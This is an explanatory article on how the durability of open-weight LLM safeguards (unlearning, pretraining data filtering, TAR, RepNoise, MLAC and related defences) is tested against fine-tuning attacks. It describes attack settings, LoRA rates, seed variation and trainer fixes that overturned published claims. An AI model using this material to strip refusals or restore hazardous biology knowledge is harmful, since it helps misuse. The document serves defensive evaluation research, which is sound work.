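# Testing whether unlearning, data filtering and tamper-resistant training survive fine-tuning

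## What a durability claim promises

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what a language model writes in reply to a prompt. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, so a safeguard has to keep working after strangers have changed the model. A safeguard's durability is how well it does this. Researchers claim durability for unlearning, filtering of the pretraining data, and tamper-resistant training. Each claim holds only against some attackers, and much of the confusion in the field comes from not specifying which ones.

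### What a developer loses when the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse, ask customers who they are and close their accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to these measures after an open release. Filters are separate programs that the developer can ship with the model, but users don't have to run them. The developer can no longer monitor use, because the traffic doesn't pass through its machines, and it can no longer withdraw the model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million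 times a month.

Any remaining protection has to come from the weights themselves. The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains a finished model to decline harmful requests. People have further trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable this safeguard, and those models are now in circulation.

### How fine-tuning works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new and usually small dataset. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$, the standard loss is

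$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of the answer after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is small when the model finds the desired answer likely. A hospital adapting a model to its discharge letters and an attacker with a file of harmful questions and answers can both minimise this same quantity.

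Training lowers the loss in steps. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$. (Practical optimisers such as AdamW also rescale the step.) The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The model changes little in the steps available if the rate is too low, and may stop producing coherent text if it is too high. A schedule varies the rate over the run. Warmup raises it gradually over the first steps, and cosine decay then lowers it smoothly. The batch size is the number of examples averaged into one step. The random seed fixes, among other things, the order of the examples, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds end with different weights.

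In a durability test, these settings define the attack, whereas in ordinary machine learning they are mostly routine details. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists six attack configurations of 1,000 steps each at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. They differ in batch size (32 or 64), warmup (none, 30 steps or 100), whether the rate then stays constant or decays, the dataset, and how many of the weights the attacker trains. At batch size 64, a run processes 64,000 examples, counting repeats.

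The number of trained weights matters because full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every weight, needs a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 16 the attacker trains 131,072 numbers instead, under 1% of that. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

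The saving need not make the attack much weaker. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that it trains all the layers and uses a suitable learning rate. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the result, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that LoRA uses roughly 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. The experiments used instruction-following and reasoning data and did not involve safeguards, but they suggest an easy way to get a durability test wrong. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, people often use their full fine-tuning rate for LoRA by mistake. A tester who does that runs a weak attack, which makes the safeguard look more durable than it is.

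### Why refusals go first

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 100 pairs of harmful questions and answers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test instructions, as judged by GPT-4. That rate rose to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. At their batch size of 64, six steps are fewer than four passes over the 100 examples.

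Their explanation is that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and its probabilities differed from those of the untrained base model far more at the start of a harmful answer than further on. The base model, which had no refusal training, answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". So much of a model's apparent safety can depend on its opening phrase. When an attacker trains on harmful answers, the loss and gradients are largest at those early positions, so the model loses the opening phrase first, and refusal training had changed little of what comes after it.

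The six-step result comes from one small 2023 model, but later papers still use the diagnosis. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) explains fine-tuning attacks in the same way, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats the shallowness of current safety training as known.

### Three safeguards, two aims

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a chosen topic from the text on which a model first trains, so that the model never learns the topic. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology with possible weapons uses, using a list of suspect terms and a small classifier applied to the documents that the list caught. The method is conceptually simple, but developers must decide what to filter before pretraining, the most expensive part of development. If they discover a gap in the filter afterwards, they may have to train again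 from scratch.

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model on two datasets so that it loses the content of one, the forget set, and behaves as before on the other, the retain set. In one experiment in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the forget set consists of papers and documents on hazardous subjects, and the retain set is Wikitext, a general text collection. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) in a chosen direction on hazardous text and keeps them near their original values on harmless text. They argued that a jailbroken model cannot reveal information it does not contain. But they made this argument for closed models, where the provider can apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and before serving the result. With open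 weights, the attacker fine-tunes the model after the developer has applied unlearning.

Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for that attacker. Some methods, such as TAR (2024), simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights until the simulated attack achieves little. Others, such as RepNoise (2024), scramble the model's internal representation of harmful text in the hope that later training can't use it to restore harmful behavior.

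*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a toolkit of standard attacks, distinguishes refusal-based safeguards from ignorance-based ones. Refusal-based safeguards have the model withhold knowledge it has, while ignorance-based safeguards aim for a model that lacks the knowledge and so would be of little help even if it agreed to everything. Filtering and unlearning aim at ignorance; tamper-resistant training can serve either aim. An attacker may need only a hundred examples of compliance to end refusals, and those examples need contain nothing the model did not already know. If the model is ignorant, the attacker has to find and prepare text that supplies the missing knowledge. If a short fine-tuning run on unrelated text restores the knowledge, the model was probably never ignorant.

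### WMDP and StrongREJECT

The two aims call for different measurements. For knowledge, most of the literature uses WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Since publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. Li and colleagues say that a low score suggests the model lacks the knowledge it would need to help with weapons, but that a high score doesn't show it could help, because it may be unable to put the pieces together. Later tests have found that low scores also have weaknesses as evidence.

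For refusals, a common measure is StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, among them illegal goods, disinformation and violence, and a grading model that scores each answer by

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, while an answer that complies and is rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.625. Souly and colleagues built the measure because earlier graders counted any failure to refuse as a success, even if the answer was rambling or nonsense. To make grading easy, they chose questions that a person with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour. A high StrongREJECT score is therefore evidence that a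 model is willing to comply, but only weak evidence that it has rare or dangerous expertise.

### The five parts of a claim

Qi, Wei and colleagues compare durability with the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A burglar with an hour to spare is outside the rating, and a jeweller can still make good use of it. A durability claim of the same quality has five parts:

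1. The attacker's permitted tools: full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA, deleting weights, altering activations, or anything at all.
2. The attack budget: steps, data, compute and number of tries.
3. The measure of harm or knowledge, including how the tester puts the questions and reads the answers.
4. The threshold on that measure at which the safeguard counts as broken.
5. The utility floor: the general ability that the attacked model must keep for the attack to count.

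Suppose a laboratory releases a model and claims that an attacker who uses full-parameter fine-tuning, with 1,000 steps per run, batch size 64 and ten tries, cannot raise the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 40% without losing more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. The table gives invented results from tests of this claim. Each row after the first changes one part of the claim.

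| Part changed | Best attack that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% accuracy, 4% of general ability lost | Holds |
| Tools: LoRA also permitted | 52% accuracy, 3% lost | Fails |
| Budget: 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 | 47% accuracy, 6% lost | Fails |
| Measure: a grader reads the full written answer instead of the likeliest letter | 43% accuracy, same attacked model as in the first row | Fails |
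| Threshold: 30% instead of 40% | 34% accuracy, same attacked model as in the first row | Fails |
| Utility floor: a loss of up to 20% permitted | 45% accuracy, 18% lost, at a high learning rate | Fails |

The released model is the same in every row. A laboratory whose claim failed in the second row could also make the claim hold by excluding LoRA from the permitted tools. That would be honest if the laboratory stated the exclusion, but real attackers would still use LoRA.

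The utility floor can mislead most easily, because a strict floor disqualifies attacks and so favours the defender. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model loses at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, with clear jumps for two smaller Qwen models. There is still good reason to have a floor, because with no limit, some attacked models scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT but had lost so much ability that they might be of no practical use to a criminal.

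Thresholds vary just as much. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's own summary of the filtering work, counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if its WMDP biology score after an attack stays below that of the unfiltered model. This is a much easier condition to meet than staying near 25%.

### Against which attacker

Qi, Wei and colleagues call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if doing so is significantly harder. EleutherAI treats these as two very different properties, calling the first tamper-robustness and the second tamper-resistance, and claims only tamper-resistance for its filtered models. It does not expect those models to withstand fine-tuning on an arbitrary amount of good data, but hopes tamper-resistance will be enough against people who have little such data.

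Casper and colleagues write that an attacker with enough fine-tuning and enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make this harder. It is unclear how much harder. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result that Casper and colleagues know of from outside testers is several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so step counts are a poor measure of cost. Any real obstacle is more likely to be the cost of the data, which nobody has yet estimated well.

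How to aggregate results also depends on which attacker is assumed. Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who accidentally remove a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for an innocent purpose, from worst-case security, which concerns anyone trying to remove them. If nineteen of twenty attacks leave accuracy at 27% and one brings it to 60%, the mean is just under 29%, which fairly describes what a random choice of settings would do. But an attacker who can try all twenty gets 60%. A safeguard that survives only innocent fine-tuning is still worth having, because users do remove safeguards by accident, but its developer should claim only that level of protection.

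For deliberate misuse, even the worst case within a single attacker's budget may overstate the protection a safeguard gives, because people who tamper with open-weight models also share the results. If one well-equipped group restores the missing knowledge and uploads the new weights, anyone can download them, including the actors with little data whom the safeguard was meant to stop.

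## How tamper-resistant training is meant to work

A developer who wants the weights themselves to resist fine-tuning can act only before release. The developer therefore has to base the training on a guess about what attackers will do, and the methods differ mainly in that guess. Anyone who knows the guess can predict fairly well which attacks are worth trying.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set a goal for this kind of training: adapting the released model to a harmful task should cost so much that an adversary would rather start from scratch. They wrote the goal as a comparison between two models:

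$$\mathcal{E}^n(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $\theta^r$ is random untrained weights, $D_n$ is $n$ examples of the harmful task, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker has the resources to try, and $M$ is performance on the task. An ideal defence brings $\mathcal{E}^n$ to zero or below, so that starting from the released weights gives the attacker no advantage over starting from random ones. Each of the two maxima is the attacker's best result among the procedures it tries.

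Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. In the inner loop the developer plays the attacker, fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps and recording the harmful loss $\ell^h_k$ after each step $k$. In the outer loop the developer changes the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \left( \ell^d - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^h_k \right)$$

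where $\ell^d$ is the loss on a task the model should still do well and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The minus sign inside the brackets does the blocking, since the update lowers $\ell^d$ and raises the losses along the simulated attack. It rewards starting weights from which the attack goes badly, which is a stronger property than doing badly before any attack. The simulated attacker also gets better during training, because MLAC tunes its output layer and its learning rate to make the attack succeed.

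A high loss on its own is poor evidence that a model lacks information, which matters for later methods. On a yes-or-no task, for example, a model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but an attacker can get the right answers by reversing them. Henderson and colleagues therefore recalibrated the simulated attacker's outputs before computing the loss.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC in a small experiment with BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to stay good at identifying a person's profession while resisting fine-tuning to identify their gender. The attacker got 50 fine-tuning trials to search over learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze, and the researchers repeated the search with six random seeds. After MLAC, the attacker did about as well as with an untrained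 model, whatever the size of the attacker's dataset. An older method, which removes gender information from the weights without simulating fine-tuning, made no apparent difference once the attacker began to train. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps in MLAC was enough to block the attacker almost completely, although the attacker could take up to 1,000.

That last number is encouraging because it means resistance can extend well past the attack the developer simulated. But the setting favoured the defender in other ways. The developer knew the harmful task in advance and had data for it, and the attacker did not use adapters, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Henderson and colleagues left adapters, larger models and the attacker's computing costs to later work.

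### RepNoise: replacing structure with noise

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which aims to remove useful structure from a language model's activations on harmful text, without simulating an attacker. Activations are the vectors that each layer produces for every token. If the structure remained, an attacker could use fine-tuning to build harmful answers from it.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the training objective into three parts: it makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, preserves general ability on harmless tasks, and pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise. In the notation of Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, with the noise term written out, this becomes

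$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\, \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \alpha \sum_{l} \text{MMD}^2(Z_l, G)$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is ordinary training for a safe and useful model: refusals on harmful prompts, correct answers on harmless ones.
- $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the average prediction loss on harmful questions paired with answers that comply. Because of the minus sign, training drives it up.
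- $Z_l$ is the distribution of activations at layer $l$ on harmful text, and $G$ is Gaussian noise.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the noise term and the harmful loss count.

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are when one has only samples from each:

$$\text{MMD}^2(Z, G) = \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g, g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z, g)]$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are two activations on harmful text, $g$ and $g'$ are two samples of noise, and $k$ is a similarity function, large for vectors that lie close together. If the harmful activations resemble one another more than they resemble noise, the MMD is large. Training brings it down until the two sets are hard to tell apart.

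The noise term applies at every layer. If the developer scrambled only the last few, the earlier layers would still hold the information and an attacker would need to retrain only the end of the network. *Representation Noising* also found that the method removed harmful information less effectively without the step that raises the harmful loss layer by layer. In other ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time), the number of different examples made a major difference to the defence's quality. Running the defence for more passes over its data produced a model that was easy to attack, so a developer cannot count on longer training to make a model more durable.

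According to Qi and colleagues, RepNoise's developers originally claimed that a Llama-2-7B-chat model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The main attacks used learning rates of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, and the developers acknowledged that higher rates could overcome the defense. They did not claim resistance to other ways of editing the weights, such as pruning.

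A refusal rate doesn't show whether RepNoise has achieved its stated purpose of removing information, because a model can refuse to give information it still has. The noise term constrains the activations only at the weights the developer releases, so it doesn't guarantee anything about what the model contains after fine-tuning. Harmful training examples also add information of their own. Each gradient step can rebuild some of the structure that the noise replaced, and nothing in the formula slows this down.

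### TAR: noise first, then simulated attacks

TAR combines the two ideas. Its developers worked mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on hazardous knowledge, with a smaller experiment on refusals.

Their initial safeguard, Random Mapping, assigns every token a fixed random vector $r(x)$ and trains the model's activations $h_\theta(x)$ on hazardous text to point the same way:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{TR}}} \big[ 1 - \cos\big(h_\theta(x), r(x)\big) \big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

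$D_{\text{TR}}$ is the hazardous text, $D_{\text{retain}}$ the retain set and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ the usual next-token loss. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the bracket shrinks as the activations line up with their random targets. Random Mapping alone lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, accuracy averaged about 60%, so the knowledge was still there and not hard to recover.

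The next stage is meant to fix that. The developer minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta); D_{\text{TR}}\big) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of simulated attacks, $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ scores how far the attack got, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ protects ordinary ability, and the two $\lambda$s are weights, set to 4 and 1 for biology. One round goes like this:

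1. Copy the current weights and draw an attack, which is a choice of dataset and learning rate.
2. Fine-tune the copy for 64 steps. At intervals along the way (every four steps, for instance), compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ on a held-out batch of hazardous text.
3. Discard the copy and compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ at the original weights.
4. Add up the gradients, weighted by the $\lambda$s, and use the sum to update the original weights.

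TAR's developers ran 750 of these rounds on eight large GPUs. The update in step 4 is an approximation. TAR computes the tamper-resistance gradients on the attacked copy, then applies them to the original weights as if they had been computed there. In a model with eight billion parameters, calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would alter the outcome 64 steps later would take far more computation.

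What should $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ be? MLAC's answer was to maximise the attacker's loss. When TAR's developers adapted MLAC to language models, training diverged, and even after they capped the loss, accuracy on the biology questions averaged 50.6% after attack. In their own method, maximising the attacker's loss raised it only at the first simulated step. They switched to entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_v \log p_v, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}} = -H$$

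where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, and the entropy is averaged over the positions in the text. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens the maximum is $\log 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. A model can have a huge loss by being confidently wrong, and perhaps an attacker can correct that quickly, much as it could reverse the answers in MLAC's yes-or-no task. With high entropy the model has no preference that an attacker could turn around. This explanation is conjecture, but the measured effect was clear: entropy eventually rose at all the simulated steps.

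In one test, the attacker fine-tuned a TAR model on biology text for 1,000 steps, and the model's loss never fell below 7. At a loss of 7, the model assigns the correct next token a probability of about one in 1,100 (the geometric mean over tokens). When the same attack was run on a model trained with an ordinary unlearning method, the loss fell in under 20 steps to a level that indicates the model has recovered the knowledge.

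### What TAR's developers claimed

Qi and colleagues cite TAR as resisting 28 test attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but those figures come from an earlier version of its results. The current version lists 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, all 500 steps long.

| Biology results | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Steps per attack | 1,000 by default, some 5,000 | 500 |
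| WMDP accuracy before attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Mean WMDP accuracy after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU without related subjects) | 54.9% | 54.7% |

The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions and 67.3% on general knowledge. The defence lowered the general-knowledge score by almost a fifth before any attack. In the current version, mean accuracy after attack was 27.1% for chemistry and 28.6% for cybersecurity. The claim of 5,000 steps should not be applied to the current figures.

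The attacks varied the optimiser, learning rate, schedule, batch size and dataset, which made this a broad test for its time. But the headline figures are means, and TAR's developers said the method was not robust to LoRA, which was used in two of the 28 attacks. In a hypothetical case where those two attacks restored accuracy to the undefended 70.5% and the other 26 left it at 28%, the mean would be 31%, about what they reported.

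TAR's weakness to LoRA is to be expected, since every attack simulated in training updated all the weights. Developers can patch such a weakness, but they have to know about the attack. TAR's developers expected this fix to be easy because they had patched a similar weakness before. An early TAR model was vulnerable to fine-tuning first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, which left its accuracy at 63.9%. After the developers added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulations, accuracy after a 1,000-step version fell to 24.7%.

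Harmless fine-tuning seemed to leave the safeguard in place. Training a TAR model on economics raised its economics score from 56.7% to 64.2% and left its WMDP biology accuracy at 24.0%. The refusal version was much less effective. After attack, it complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Qi and colleagues describe this benefit as marginal.

### Fifteen defences, four templates

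Many more methods have appeared since TAR. Zloczower and colleagues classify fifteen, twelve of them published since 2025, by what the defender wants to happen during an attack. Anchoring methods aim to keep the harmful loss high so that the attack makes no progress. Self-destruction methods let the harmful loss fall but aim to ruin the model's general ability at the same time, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. Twelve of the fifteen are anchoring methods, including MLAC. Henderson and colleagues called their MLAC models self-destructing, but the training loss only blocks the harmful task and does not damage the rest of the model.

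Zloczower and colleagues also reduce the fifteen losses to four templates. All four build on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$, a safety loss for refusals plus a capability loss for useful answers.

**Robust basin.** The defender trains the model to stay safe under any small disturbance $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

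Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during training. It finds the disturbance, within a set size limit, that most weakens the model's refusals, then adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses under that disturbance. The method relies on later fine-tuning shifting the activations by no more than that limit.

**Information removal** uses the RepNoise loss given above, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \beta \mathcal{L}_h + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}$, where $R_{\text{purge}}$ is any term that removes useful structure from the activations on harmful text.

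**Look-ahead.** The defender simulates an attack on harmful data $D_h$ and penalises what comes out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

MLAC and TAR have this form. In Booster the simulated attack is a single normalised gradient step, and the penalty is the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss. With $g = \nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$ and a step of length $s$,

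$$R = \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta - s \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right) \approx s \lVert g \rVert$$

Booster roughly makes the gradient of the harmful loss small at the released weights. The gradient may still be large a short distance away, and the penalty does not measure this. CTRAP also simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, but it trains the model to self-destruct, so that after the step it answers general dialogue with a fixed error token.

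**Coupling trap.** The defender ties progress on harmful data $D_h$ to damage on harmless data $D_c$, without simulating an attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

SEAM trains the model so that the harmful gradient $g_h$ and the capability gradient $g_c$ point in opposing directions. A harmful step of size $\eta$ changes the capability loss by about $-\eta\, g_c \cdot g_h$, so the loss rises when the dot product is negative. SDD instead trains the model on harmful questions paired with fluent answers on unrelated subjects, in the hope that an attacker who undoes this training will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

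An attacker might get around this coupling and keep the model useful by training on harmless data alongside the harmful data. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small step lowers both losses. That holds for a single small step, but only an experiment can show whether the approach works over a whole attack on SEAM, and Zloczower and colleagues trained on harmful data alone.

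| Template | Methods | What the defender prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Disturbances up to a fixed size |
| Information removal | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) | Reuse of the activations present at release |
| Look-ahead | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) | One gradient step, or a short simulated attack |
| Coupling trap | SEAM, SDD | Harmful training that follows the trained link |

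The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Zloczower and colleagues put AntiDote, which trains against generated LoRA patches, in the robust basin group in their table but describe it under look-ahead in the text. LoX involves no further training and only amplifies the weight changes that safety training has already made.

### How far the argument from limited attackers goes

Zloczower and colleagues argue from these templates that enough fine-tuning will defeat tamper-resistant training in general. Each loss contains a finite model of the attacker, and nothing enforces the protection after release, so continued training will eventually move the released model beyond whatever the defender prepared for.

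The formulas support much of the premise. Vaccine bounds the perturbation it trains against, Booster simulates one attack step, and TAR simulates 64. SEAM sets the relation between two gradients only during the defender's own training. RepNoise fits the premise less well because its loss is defined on the activations and doesn't model an attacker.

Tamper-resistant training gives a reason to expect protection only against the kinds of attack it simulated, but some protection may extend to other attacks because neural networks often generalise beyond their training. Both defences did so in the original experiments. MLAC was trained against 16 simulated fine-tuning steps and resisted 1,000 real ones, while TAR was trained against 64 and also resisted 1,000.

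The best evidence that the simulated attacker matters comes from TAR's developers, who trained versions with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. With longer simulations, the attacker's loss tended to stay high for longer before it dropped. This supports the argument, although resistance continued past the number of steps simulated, and the comparison covers only one method on one model.

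For the other templates, the mechanism is still conjecture. Zloczower and colleagues continued one attack on six of the fifteen defences, and harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, as they had predicted. None of the six came from the information-removal template. They measured harmfulness and general ability but not how far the weights or activations had moved, so the results cannot establish that the defences failed because the models had left a protected region. They suggest that an attack crosses a flat stretch of harmful loss and then reaches a slope, but they call this one possible mechanism and have not established it for every anchoring method.

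Even if every step held, the argument would not show how much fine-tuning it takes to break the defence. All training is finite, so the argument applies equally to a defence that delays the attacker by ten minutes and to one that makes the attack take more resources than building a model from scratch, which was the original goal of Henderson and colleagues. To tell the two apart, a tester has to keep attacking and compare the time and compute used with what the same attack needs on an undefended model.

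## How reruns, new schedules and longer training overturned published results

The RepNoise and TAR teams released their models and attack code, so anyone could repeat the attacks that the two defences had survived. Qi and colleagues did this in December 2024. They used only fine-tuning, which both teams had claimed their defences could resist, and altered the attacks in small steps. Together, these simple changes overturned most of the teams' claims.

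### Five seeds instead of one

The RepNoise attack code presented the harmful examples in the same order every time, and the test code always chose the model's most likely next token. Nothing in the procedure was random, so a second run would have given the same score. Qi and colleagues shuffled the attack data and ran every attack with five seeds, keeping the original model, code, datasets, settings and harmfulness classifier. Each attack made one pass over 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs in batches of four, for 250 or 2,500 steps.

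RepNoise's developers published accurate scores for a single run, but scores varied widely between runs. The published scores lay within the range of the five runs, and Qi and colleagues got the same scores when they switched the shuffling off. At learning rates of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, however, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat did after the same attack.

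TAR gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran three attacks from the original evaluation with five seeds each. All three attacks used 1,000 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning on the biology forget set at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Before any attack, the model scored around 25% on WMDP's biology questions.

| Attack on TAR | Result its developers reported | Highest of five seeds |
|---|---|---|
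| Batch size 32, constant learning rate | No recovery | Over 60% |
| Batch size 64, constant learning rate | About 45% | Over 60% |
| Batch size 64, 30 warmup steps, then constant | No recovery | Over 60% |

The undefended model scores about 70%, so the best runs recovered most of the lost accuracy. The published figures again fell within the range of the five runs.

TAR's developers had written their code to shuffle the training data. Qi and colleagues found that the software library that later prepared the data for training could put the examples back into a fixed order, overriding the user's seed. A tester who set five different seeds might therefore have run the same attack five times without noticing. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the dataset before passing it to the library.

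It is a little surprising that the order of the examples matters so much. The attack draws on 6,046 examples, so 1,000 steps at batch size 64 go through all of them more than ten times. By the end, the model has trained on nearly the same material equally often, whatever the seed. The seed mostly changes which examples come first, which suggests that something unusual happens in the first few steps.

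### A different trainer

The trainer is the program that loads the examples, computes the loss and updates the weights during fine-tuning. The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's supervised fine-tuning trainer, which many people have used and corrected. The attacks on RepNoise then succeeded more consistently and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful.

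An error in the original attack may partly explain the RepNoise result. When a batch contains texts of different lengths, the program pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. The RepNoise attack code computed the loss on every token, including the question and the padding, so part of each update trained the model to predict padding. Qi and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers, which are what an attacker wants the model to learn. This kind of mistake is easy to miss in a durability test because it weakens the attack and makes the defense look better, whereas in most machine learning a bug in the training code makes the results worse and prompts someone to look for it.

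The comparison of trainers is harder to interpret than the comparison of seeds. Qi and colleagues describe the trainer as the only difference, but their appendix shows that for RepNoise they also sampled the model's answers at random, whereas the original code picked the most likely token each time. We therefore can't tell how much of the change came from the trainer, the loss or the sampling. The comparison with the undefended model still holds, since they attacked and tested both models in the same way.

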